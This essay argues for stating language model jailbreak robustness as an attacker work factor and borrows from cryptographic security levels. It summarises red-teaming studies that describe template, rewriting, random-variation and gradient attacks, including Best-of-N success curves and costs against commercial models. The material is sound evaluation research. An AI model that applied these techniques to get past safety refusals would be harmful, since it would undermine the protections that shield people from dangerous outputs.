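# Stating language model jailbreak robustness as attacker work factor

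## What a single success rate leaves out

Companies train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making a weapon or writing a phishing email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. To describe how well a model resists jailbreaks, testers usually report one number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded.

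Engineers in older branches of computer security state a system's strength as a work factor rather than a success rate. The work factor is the effort or resources an attacker would need to break the system. Cryptographers use this measure when they rate a cipher in bits of security, and several research groups now apply it to language models by counting the attacker's attempts, computation, hours or dollars.

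### The parts of a jailbreak test

A jailbreak test needs a list of harmful requests, an attack that rewords them, a target model, a judge that decides whether an answer counts as a success, and a budget that limits how much the attacker may try. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a current industry test that put 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crime and hate, to eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The models received the requests first as written and then in versions transformed by known attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% of the total for the original requests to 18.65% for the transformed ones. The budget was one message and one answer, with no second try. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a far larger test,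 which covers four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts.

The choice of requests can distort a success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier evaluation and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged that answering one would clearly violate the provider's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be harmless. The earlier evaluation had reported success rates above 80% in that category.

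Attacks differ mainly in how they find the wording.

- A template attack puts the request into a fixed frame, such as a role-play scenario.
- A rewriting attack uses a second language model, which reads the target's refusal and proposes a new version; a well-known example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement).
- A random-variation attack makes small changes to the text, such as its spelling or capitalisation, and resubmits it until something gets through.
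- An optimisation attack uses the target's weights to calculate which string of characters, added to the request, makes a compliant answer most likely; GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) works this way.

Optimisation of this kind is a white-box attack because it needs the weights. Templates, rewriting and random variation are black-box attacks because they need only the model's responses. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts published attacks into seven types, including attacks that lead a model towards the forbidden answer over several turns of conversation. Two other terms can apply to attacks of any type. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works on most requests in a harm domain, such as biological weapons.

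The judge that labels answers as safe or unsafe also makes mistakes. It is usually another language model, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers. Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found that it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The 37.9% rate cannot hold across the whole benchmark, since a judge with that error rate would have reported at least 37.9% unsafe answers under attack, about twice the 18.65% it did report. Presumably the labelled answers were harder to judge than average. Either way, 18.65% is a rough figure, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating such rates as precise.

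Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human-checked labels and found that four common automated judges did little better than chance. Their sample included only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The finding therefore applies to the doubtful cases, but those cases decide the score in a jailbreak test.

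### From a success rate to a work factor

Suppose two models receive the same request for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it immediately, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, although the second model took ten times as many attempts to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and reports measurements that show the same pattern. Within ten steps, a template attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 94% of requests to the largest, but it needed nearly three times as much computation to reach 50% on the largest model.

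A curve keeps the information that the single percentage loses. Let C be the most that an attacker may spend on each request, in some stated unit, and let S(C) be the share of requests that the attacker has broken by then. Plotting S against C gives the attack curve. It can only rise or stay level, because a request that has once succeeded still counts as broken when the budget grows. When the unit is attempts, S(N) is what papers often write as ASR@N, the success rate after N attempts. The work factor at a target success rate τ is the smallest spending at which the curve reaches that target:

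$$W(\tau) = \min\{\,C : S(C) \ge \tau\,\}$$

Here are invented results for two models under the same attack.

| Attempts allowed per request (C) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: share of requests broken | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Model B: share of requests broken | 2% | 20% | 80% | 90% |

W(50%) is the number of attempts at the first entry in a model's row that is at least 50%. It is 10 for Model A and 100 for Model B, so it is ten times higher for B. The order reverses at τ = 80%, where W(80%) is 1,000 for Model A and still 100 for Model B. A tester who reported only ASR@1,000 would have reported 90% for both. These readings are coarse. The table shows only that Model B reaches 50% after more than 10 attempts and at most 100.

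Neither model reaches 95% within 1,000 attempts, so W(95%) for this attack is above 1,000 by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such a result censored because the test ended before the event occurred. Ehghaghi and colleagues record such cases as infinite, which is convenient in a table but does not mean that the attack would never reach 95%.

The work factor is the least work an attacker must do, but a tester can only run known attacks, and someone else may have one that takes less work. If the judge correctly identifies successful jailbreaks, a measured W(τ) is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a new attack can suddenly lower the measured value without any change to the model.

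### Two meanings of "success rate"

"The attack has a 50% success rate" can mean that the attack breaks half of the requests on a list within the budget, or that it has an even chance of breaking a given request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attack success rate (ASR), despite its name, normally has the first meaning. It counts the goals an attacker achieved, whether each took one attempt or several hundred.

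If each attempt on a given request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. But p differs from request to request, and an average across requests hides the differences. Two models could each comply with 20% of requests on the first attempt but respond differently to repeated attempts. If a fifth of the requests always work on the first model and the rest never do, further attempts add nothing. If every request has a 20% chance on the second, ten attempts per request succeed on about 89% of requests.

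Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They drew 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. As temperature rose, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts still rose, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An earlier paper had reported an 89% success rate for an attack that varies these settings, compared with 31% for GCG, but the first attack used 392 answers per request and GCG used one.

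Plain repetition is a strong attack. Asking a Llama 2 model each of the 160 requests on the flawed list 50 times, unaltered, succeeded for 83% of them. The earlier evaluation reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, but it used a different judge, so the comparison is loose. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that researchers usually score an attack on a single answer, and that sampling more answers can change how models rank on safety.

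Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. A developer who wants to know how much of a usage policy holds up under attack needs the share of requests that can be broken. Someone worried about one particular request, such as a route to a nerve agent, needs the chance of breaking that request, which an average over mostly milder requests predicts poorly. A work factor has the same ambiguity, since W(50%) could mean the effort needed to break half the list or the effort needed for an even chance on one request. Because S is defined above as a share of requests, W(50%) here means the first.

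### Two critiques from 2026

Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them assessed attacks only by attack success rate (ASR). Two papers published in 2026 tested what assessments miss when they rely on ASR alone.

Most attacks have settings, and papers tend to report results for the best combination. PAIR, for example, comes with three alternative instructions for the model that rewrites the request, and its user must also choose how many rounds to run. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine combinations of settings for PAIR and 36 for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a simple cipher and then sends the request in it. For each attack, they used the same 100 requests and counted how many succeeded with the best combination and how many succeeded with at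 least one.

| Attack and target | Mean of all settings | Best single setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The last row is the most striking, because a developer who read "17%" would have missed more than half of the requests that the attack could break. Maple and colleagues want every paper to list the settings it tried, the success rate of each, and the best and mean rates. They add two summary figures: Union Coverage, which is the last column of the table, and the Variant Sensitivity Measure, which is the gap between best and mean divided by the best. PAIR on Mistral-7B, for example, scores (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.42. They answer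 the objection that a real attacker would use the best setting by saying that a real attacker can use several.

The reply is fair, but an attacker who uses 36 settings also makes 36 tries per request. Some of the gain may come from repetition alone, and the study did not test this by running the best setting 36 times. The sensitivity figure is limited because it depends on which settings the researchers included. Many of the bijection settings scored zero, and an attacker would drop those early. Union Coverage is the more reliable measure. It is in effect one point on an attack curve, with effort measured by the number of settings tried.

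Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) varied the judge and the budget in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests and scored the results with three judges: a keyword rule that counts any answer lacking a stock refusal phrase as a success, a trained classifier, and a larger language model following written scoring instructions. An attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the keyword rule and 2.7% according to the language model. The researchers read the answers from one target and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

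The attack budget mattered nearly as much. A template that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored 32% with one answer per request, while a rewriting attack allowed up to 25 answers scored 64%. When both attacks were allowed at most five answers per request, the template scored 66% and the rewriting attack scored 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

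In a third experiment, they asked Llama 2 each request 100 times, unaltered and at an ordinary temperature. The three judges put the share of requests broken at 100%, 80% and 50%, and their own informal reading put it at about 42%. Part of that spread may come from errors that accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, independently each time, then after 50 attempts it will report success on about 39% of the requests that the model never answered. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, the random-variation attack had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after correction for false alarms. False alarms push an attack curve up and make the work factor look smaller than it is.

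The October study is small, uses old models, and includes only one run of each experiment, so its percentages don't apply to any model in current use. But the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too wide to attribute to chance. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ASR merges four things: how fully the model complied, how severe the resulting harm would be, the resources the attacker used, and how much the outcome depends on settings. They would report each separately and add a curve of success against the number of attempts. They are wary of combining the four into one indicator, and the same caution applies to a work factor at a single τ. In the invented table above, Model B looks ten times stronger than Model A on W(50%) alone, but ten times weaker on W(80%) alone.

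## How cryptography states the strength of a cipher

An attack on a cipher also has an attack curve, but cryptographers state the cipher's strength as one number and seldom specify the success rate. They can do this because the choice of success rate barely changes the number for a good cipher.

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, a string of bits. Anyone who knows the cipher but lacks the key can try every key in turn. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A cipher has n bits of security, or a security level of n, if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n operations, where one operation is usually one trial encryption. The security level is the base-2 logarithm of a work factor. Like every measured work factor, it gives only an upper bound on the work an attacker needs to do.

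### The main figures

The table gives the usual ratings for DES, the US encryption standard of 1977, and for two ciphers that replaced it.

| Cipher | Key length | Security level | Best published attack on the full cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 56 bits | 56 bits | 2^39 to 2^43 operations, given 2^43 known message blocks |
| Triple DES | 168 bits | 112 bits | 2^113 operations, with 2^88 blocks of memory |
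| AES-128 | 128 bits | 128 bits | 2^126.1 operations, given 2^88 message blocks |

Triple DES encrypts each message three times with three separate DES keys, which total 168 bits. An attacker who has one message in both plain and encrypted form can avoid trying all 2^168 combinations. The attacker encrypts the plain message under each of the 2^56 possible first keys and stores the results. The attacker then undoes the last two layers of the encrypted message under each of the 2^112 possible pairs of second and third keys, and looks for a match in the stored list. This reduces the work to about 2^112 operations, so Triple DES is rated at 112 bits rather than 168.

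The 2011 attack on AES-128 takes about 2^126.1 operations, roughly a quarter of the 2^128 needed to try every key. In strict usage, any attack that takes less work than the designers claimed was needed breaks a cipher, so AES-128 has been "broken" for fifteen years. In practice, 2^126.1 operations are as infeasible as 2^128. The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson proposed in *Too Much Crypto* (2020) reserving "broken" for attacks of at most 2^80 operations, which someone could plausibly carry out.

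The DES row gives a rating of 56 bits even though the best attack takes far fewer than 2^56 operations. That attack needs 2^43 blocks of known plaintext, about 70 terabytes, all encrypted under a single key, while trying every key needs only a block or two. An operation count leaves out data and memory, so an attack that takes fewer operations can be harder to carry out.

In RSA, a public-key scheme, each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number can read the user's messages. Factoring is much faster than trying every possible prime, so the number has to be long. Cryptographers estimate the security level from the speed of the best factoring method, which gives about 80 bits for a 1,024-bit number, 112 for 2,048 and 128 for 3,072. Estimates differ, and the engineers who maintain internet standards recommended a 3,253-bit number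 for 128 bits of security.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates its newest schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, by comparing the resources needed to break them with those needed for a reference attack. For example, slides by Regenscheid (2026) list the signature scheme ML-DSA-87 in category 5, which means that breaking it should take at least the resources of a key search on AES with a 256-bit key. With these categories, NIST doesn't have to state exactly how many operations either attack would take.

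### How much strength is enough

A real attack gives a rough idea of what these exponents mean in dollars. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin found two different inputs with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a document. The attack took about 2^61.2 operations, or two months on 900 graphics cards, and cost $75,000. At the same price per operation, 2^80 operations would cost about $34 billion, and 2^112 would cost more than a million times the world's yearly economic output. Operations differ in price and hardware improves, but hardware a thousand times cheaper would offset only about ten bits of strength.

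*Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a NIST draft, states that US federal agencies must currently use at least 112 bits. NIST had already ruled out 80-bit keys for most purposes by 2015. The draft would raise the minimum to 128 bits at the end of 2030, according to a summary by the security firm Encryption Consulting. As of mid-2026, NIST describes the final version as under internal review, so the 2019 rules remain in force.

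Regenscheid's slides also show a separate proposal to address quantum computers. NIST would deprecate RSA and similar public-key schemes after 2030, meaning that agencies could still use them at some risk, and disallow them after 2035. This includes 3,072-bit RSA, although it has the same 128-bit rating as AES-128, which would stay approved. The rating applies to an attacker with ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could factor the number RSA depends on in far fewer steps, so the rating means little without a description of the attacker's equipment.

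NIST also keeps its estimates of strength separate from its decisions about how much is enough. The latest draft of its key-management guide (Barker and Barker, 2025) no longer lists the dates when approvals expire and refers readers to the transition guide for them.

### Attacks that only sometimes succeed

Someone who tries every key will certainly find the right one, but an attacker may prefer to stop early and accept a small chance of success. If an attack runs for time T and succeeds with probability ε, the usual rule gives

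$$\text{bits of security} = \min_{\text{attacks}} \log_2 \frac{T}{\varepsilon}$$

For AES-128, one guess takes one operation and succeeds with probability 2^−128, so T/ε is 2^128. An attacker who tries 2^100 keys succeeds with probability 2^−28, and T/ε is again 2^128. The attack curve for key search is a straight line from the origin, so every point on it gives the same rating.

Suppose a cleverer attack takes 2^60 operations and recovers the key with probability 2^−20, about one in a million. The rule gives 60 + 20 = 80 bits. If the attacker can repeat the attack with independent chances of success, succeeding with probability τ takes about ln(1/(1 − τ))/ε runs, where ε is the success probability of a single run.

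| Target probability | Runs needed | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 727,000 | 2^79.5 |
| 99% | about 4.8 million | 2^82.2 |
| 99.9999% | about 14.5 million | 2^83.8 |

Raising an attacker's chance of success from even to near certain multiplies the work by 20, which is only about four bits out of 80. A cryptographer can therefore leave τ unstated. For the two invented models earlier, however, the choice between 50% and 80% reversed the ranking.

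The rule is harder to apply when the attacker has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a string of bits is an encrypted message or random noise. A coin toss gets this right half of the time, so cryptographers measure the advantage δ, which is twice the probability of a right answer, minus one. Putting δ in place of ε can give absurd results. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that should look random. For any generator with an n-bit seed, some very fast test has an advantage of about 2^(−n/2), so the rule would give the generator at most about n/2 bits of security, even though the best way to find the seed may still be to try all 2^n possibilities.

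Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter addressed this in *On the Bit Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2018). They let the attacker answer "don't know", and they replace ε with the share of the uncertainty about the secret that the attacker's answer removes:

$$\text{adv} = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here X is the secret, Y is the attacker's answer, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. When the task is to find a key, this quantity is close to ε and the old rule still holds. For a yes-or-no question, it is close to α(2β − 1)², where α is the probability that the attacker gives an answer and β is the probability that a given answer is right. If the attacker always answers, α = 1 and the expression becomes δ². With T = 2^60 and δ = 2^−20, the rating is then 60 + 40 = 100 bits instead of 80. The same square appears in detecting a slightly biased coin, where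 a bias of δ takes about 1/δ² tosses to detect.

The entropy definition gives sensible answers, but it doesn't directly describe anything an attacker would do. Shun Watanabe and Kenji Yasunaga supplied a more practical one in *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability* (2021). They imagine an inner attack A that costs T_A per run, and an outer attacker who runs it N times and combines the results. The bit security is the logarithm of the smallest total cost at which the outer attacker wins with probability at least 1 − μ, where μ is a small constant such as 1%:

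$$\text{bits of security} = \min_{A,\,N}\{\log_2(N \cdot T_A) : \Pr[\text{win}] \ge 1-\mu\}$$

For finding a key, this agrees with log2(T/ε) up to a small constant, which is consistent with the table of repeated runs. In the biased-coin case, it gives about log2(T/δ²).

Watanabe and Yasunaga's definition is the closest in cryptography to the work factor W(τ) for jailbreaks. Both give the least work needed to reach a fixed success level, and 1 − μ corresponds to τ. Their probability is taken over randomly chosen secrets, and one random AES key is about as hard to find as another. But W(τ) covers requests of unequal difficulty, so the extra work needed to go from 50% to 99% has to be measured.

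### Where the term comes from

Cryptographers measured an attacker's effort in hours of work before they measured it in operations. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defined the work characteristic, W(N), as the average work needed to find the key from N letters of intercepted text, and suggested measuring it in man-hours. Once an attacker has enough text to determine a single key, more text makes the search easier, and W(N) falls towards a minimum.

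Shannon also asked how a designer could be sure that every method of attack would take a lot of work. He saw two ways. The designer could describe the possible methods of attack in terms general enough to cover them all, then build a cipher that resists them. Or the designer could build a cipher that can't be broken without solving a problem already known to be laborious. AES roughly follows the first approach and RSA the second, and neither approach has led to a proof that no fast attack exists.

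By 1975 "work factor" was the common name for the cost of getting around a protection. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of comparing this cost with the resources of the likely attacker. They took the principle from the design of physical safeguards such as safes, and thought it applied only imperfectly to computers. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing at a terminal would need about 26 days to try them all at five seconds per attempt, while a computer testing a million passwords a second would need less than half a second.

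Saltzer and Schroeder warned that many protection mechanisms are "not susceptible to direct work factor calculation". Defeating such a mechanism by systematic attack may be logically impossible, in which case an intruder must wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in how the system was built. The number of possible passwords is known, but nobody knows how many mistakes a system contains or how long it will take to find one.

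Software that uses a strong cipher can still be vulnerable. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. Those vulnerabilities came from programmers' errors. The rating of AES-128 applies to the mathematical cipher and doesn't measure how long it would take to find such an error.

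### Stated strengths that misled

Even when the work needed to break a cipher can be calculated, the answer can be badly wrong. In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced RSA to the public and offered $100 to anyone who could decode a message protected by a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. The column gave an estimate from Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years. A team led by Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland factored RSA-129 in April 1994, after eight months of work with about 600 volunteers and 1,600 computers.

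Faster computers explain only part of the gap. The team also used a better method, the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981. Even in 1978, Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman estimated in their own paper that factoring a 200-digit number would take 3.8 billion years. That was ten million times less than the magazine's estimate, even though the number was much larger, presumably because they had a better factoring method in mind. Factoring has continued to improve since the team factored RSA-129, which has 426 bits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reported factoring an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September, which is still well short of the 2,048 bits that correspond to the present 112-bit minimum.

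Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could search all 2^56 DES keys in a day. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, disputed this and gave a figure of about 91 years. Both sides accepted the figure of 56 bits, but it wasn't enough to determine how much a search would cost or how long it would take.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key. The machine tested about 90 billion keys per second and found the key in a public contest after 56 hours. The group was somewhat lucky, because at that speed finding a key takes just under five days on average and searching every key takes about nine. An organisation that had accepted the figure of "91 years" would have kept relying on 56-bit keys long after an attacker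 with a modest budget could break them.

A different problem arises when an attacker can reuse the same work against many targets. Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, using a large prime number that doesn't have to be secret. Many servers used the same few primes. David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues announced the Logjam attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). They exploited the fact that most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime. After a week of preparation for one 512-bit prime, they could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Breaking the first connection therefore takes about a week, but an attacker who breaks 10,000 connections that use the same prime spends an average of about two minutes on each.

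Adrian and colleagues estimated that preparing to attack a 1,024-bit prime would take a single processor core 45 million years, and that breaking each connection using that prime would then take 30 days. They thought a national government could manage the preparation, and that doing it for one prime would expose traffic to 18% of popular secure websites. The security level measures the work needed to break one connection from scratch, so it overstates the work per connection for an intelligence agency that wants to read millions that share a prime.

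Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange found the same gap in formal definitions of security. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013), they considered attacks that begin with a large table of useful values. With such a table, an attacker can break a widely used elliptic-curve scheme rated at 128 bits in about 2^85 operations. Computing the table would take about 2^170 operations, far more than an ordinary attack, so the result poses no practical threat. But the standard definitions counted only the finished attack's running time, and by those definitions the scheme falls well short of 128 bits. Anyone stating a work factor thus needs to say whether it includes preparation and how many targets the same preparation serves. This also applies to a universal jailbreak, which anyone can reuse once one person has done the work of finding it.

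### What makes the convention usable

Despite these failures, engineers choose ciphers by their bits of security, and the practice has worked well for AES. The practice depends on several conditions, the first being an exactly defined task. An attacker who has a candidate key can encrypt a known message with it and compare the result with the known ciphertext, and checking a second message rules out a chance match. No judge has to decide whether the attack mostly worked, as one must with a jailbreak.

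The definition also has to cover what the attacker may see and do. KASUMI, a cipher for third-generation mobile phones, has a 128-bit key. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir published an attack that recovers the key in less than two hours on one PC, using messages encrypted under four keys with a known relationship to one another. KASUMI has about 32 bits of security against an attacker who has such messages, but the phone system doesn't provide them, so the attack does not apply to the calls that the cipher protected.

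The design should be public as well. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the 1880s that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and Shannon made the same assumption. A secret design adds to an attacker's work, but the amount is hard to estimate, and the extra protection vanishes for every user once one person works out the design or leaks it. Secrecy also deters outside researchers, whose failed attacks would give people a reason to trust the rating.

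It is difficult to say how much outside review is enough. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant schemes, had passed several rounds of review when researchers broke it completely in about an hour on a single computer. HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had survived two years of expert review before Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to attack it. The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a symmetry that reduced the work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 operations to 2^38. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, calls that version a toy, but adds that the attack also reduced the security of a larger version from its 128-bit target to at most 108 bits.

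AES has been studied for much longer and has held up better under the same test. Cryptographers often attack weakened versions of a cipher to see how close the full version is to failing. AES-128 repeats the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Mythos improved the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, or eight to ten bits. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and Anthropic reported no attack on all ten rounds.

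Aumasson thinks language models won't break AES or similar ciphers, mainly because the ciphers' designers deliberately removed the kind of mathematical structure that made HAWK vulnerable. He also points to thousands of hours of human attacks, most of which failed and therefore went unpublished. Anthropic is more cautious about ciphers in general and notes that many have received less scrutiny than they deserve. Both could be right. The results so far fit Aumasson's distinction, but unpublished failures are weak evidence for anyone who can't see what the attackers tried.

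In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects underlying two of NIST's new standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called CIRG, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations at the smallest sizes in those standards, many more than older attacks need. The attack matters because it implies that enlarging the structured parts of the lattice would add less security than cryptographers had believed. The group expects improvements to the attack soon. It urges AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. If a company reports finding no attack but omits the effort, the result is censored at an unknown level of effort. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in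 its standards, but it also called for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in light of what AI can now do.

A cipher must also take far less work to use than to break. Someone with a 128-bit AES key encrypts a block in one operation, while an attacker without it needs about 2^126 operations to find it. Moving to a 256-bit key raises the number of rounds from ten to fourteen, which gives the user about 40% more work, but it makes the attacker's search 2^128 times longer. With that margin, a designer can overestimate the attacker's work by 20 bits, or a factor of about a million, and still have a safe cipher. HAWK has a smaller margin. Doubling its key size could restore its intended strength, but according to Anthropic this would remove many of the advantages that made it attractive.

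## Counting attempts: the Best-of-N experiment

The closest equivalent of a trial encryption for a language model is one attempt, in which the attacker sends a message and reads the answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) used this unit to plot some of the first long attack curves for commercial models, with up to 10,000 attempts per request.

Best-of-N is a random-variation attack. A program takes a harmful request, shuffles letters inside some words, changes capitals at random and alters a few characters, while keeping the text readable. It sends the result to the target model, and a judge (here GPT-4o) labels the answer. The program keeps sending new random versions, without using earlier results to choose them, until the judge labels an answer harmful or N attempts have failed.

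Hughes and colleagues ran the Best-of-N experiment on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, and read every answer the judge flagged. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three of the eight models they tested.

| Attempts allowed per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.8% | 33.5% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.4% | 41.2% | 11.1% |
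| 250 | 58.8% | 50.0% | 17.9% |
| 1,000 | 74.4% | 62.7% | 29.6% |
| 10,000 | 88.7% | 78.0% | 49.7% |

Unaltered requests sent once succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 10,000 attempts, the success rates were 78% on Sonnet and 50% on Gemini. The models differ much more in work factor, since W(50%) is about 250 attempts for Sonnet and just over 10,000 for Gemini, about 40 times as many.

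Repeating an unaltered request worked well on Llama 2, but random changes made attacks on these newer models much more successful. After 500 attempts on the strongest model from each of three companies, randomly altered requests had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many items on the list as unaltered ones.

The attack was also cheap. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o at $9 for the whole list, including the judge. That may be too low, because their cost figures rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of attempts, even though the program drops each request once it succeeds. Presumably they divided the cost of a full run evenly over its 10,000 steps. If so, the first 100 steps cost more than $9, because the program was still attempting most of the requests.

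The curve fits the list of requests as a whole much better than it fits any single request. Requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model tended to be hard on the others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. But the number of attempts needed for a given request often differed by several orders of magnitude across models and runs.

### From two points to a work factor

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their curves:

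$$-\ln(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

The left side is zero when the attack succeeds on every request, and it grows as the success rate falls. The constant a sets where the curve starts, and b sets how quickly the success rate rises with extra attempts. "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tests the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the success rate at 10,000. For text requests, the forecasts missed by 4.4 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

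Solving the formula for N turns it into a work factor:

$$W(\tau) = \left(\frac{a}{-\ln \tau}\right)^{1/b}$$

Two points are enough to fix a and b. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, take 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. The left side of the first formula is then −ln(0.41) = 0.892 at the first point and −ln(0.78) = 0.248 at the second. Dividing one by the other removes a:

$$b = \frac{\ln(0.892/0.248)}{\ln(10{,}000/100)} \approx 0.28, \qquad a = 0.892 \times 100^{\,b} \approx 3.2$$

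With these constants (unrounded), the second formula gives the following work factors.

| Target success rate τ | Attempts per request | As a power of two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 250 | 2^8 |
| 80% | about 15,000 | 2^14 |
| 90% | about 220,000 | 2^18 |
| 99% | about 1 billion | 2^30 |

This is only an illustration. The formula fits well between the two points. It predicts success rates of 50.0% at 250 attempts and 62.5% at 1,000, and the measured rates were 50.0% and 62.7%. There is no data beyond 10,000 attempts, so the experiment shows only that W(90%) exceeds 10,000 for this attack. I would not put any weight on the last row, because the estimate of 220,000 is also sensitive to the second point. It would be about 300,000 if that point were 77% and about 160,000 if it were 79%.

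Even so, the table shows that a developer could describe the same model, under the same attack, as having 8 or 18 bits of strength, depending on the choice of τ. Raising the target from 50% to 99% adds about 22 bits here, compared with less than three for the repeatable cipher attack in the previous section.

### Judge errors add up

The false alarms that added up over 50 attempts in the earlier example do far more damage over 10,000. If f is the chance of a false alarm on each harmless answer, the chance of at least one in N independent attempts is

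$$1-(1-f)^N$$

Even a judge that makes this error only once in 10,000 answers will, after 10,000 attempts per request, have reported a false success on 63% of the requests that the model never answered. Keeping that figure to 1% would require an error rate of about one in a million. Real errors aren't independent. A judge rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a harmful answer, and its errors cluster on odd answers, which scrambled requests often produce.

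Hughes and colleagues kept seeing the same kinds of false alarm, such as answers that merely restated the request, answers too short to be useful, and answers in which the model tried to decode the scrambled text instead of acting on it. Their program therefore ignored answers of 50 words or fewer, near-copies of the request, and answers containing certain telltale phrases. They then read whatever the judge still flagged. This was manageable because the program stopped at the first flagged answer for each request, leaving at most 159 answers to read per run.

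Human review removes the false successes but can miss real ones. Once a person rejects the flagged answer, the request counts as unbroken, even though the program stopped early and might have succeeded later. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at high N. A work factor read from the flat part would be too large. They suggest fixing this by resuming the attack after each rejected answer, but they didn't do it.

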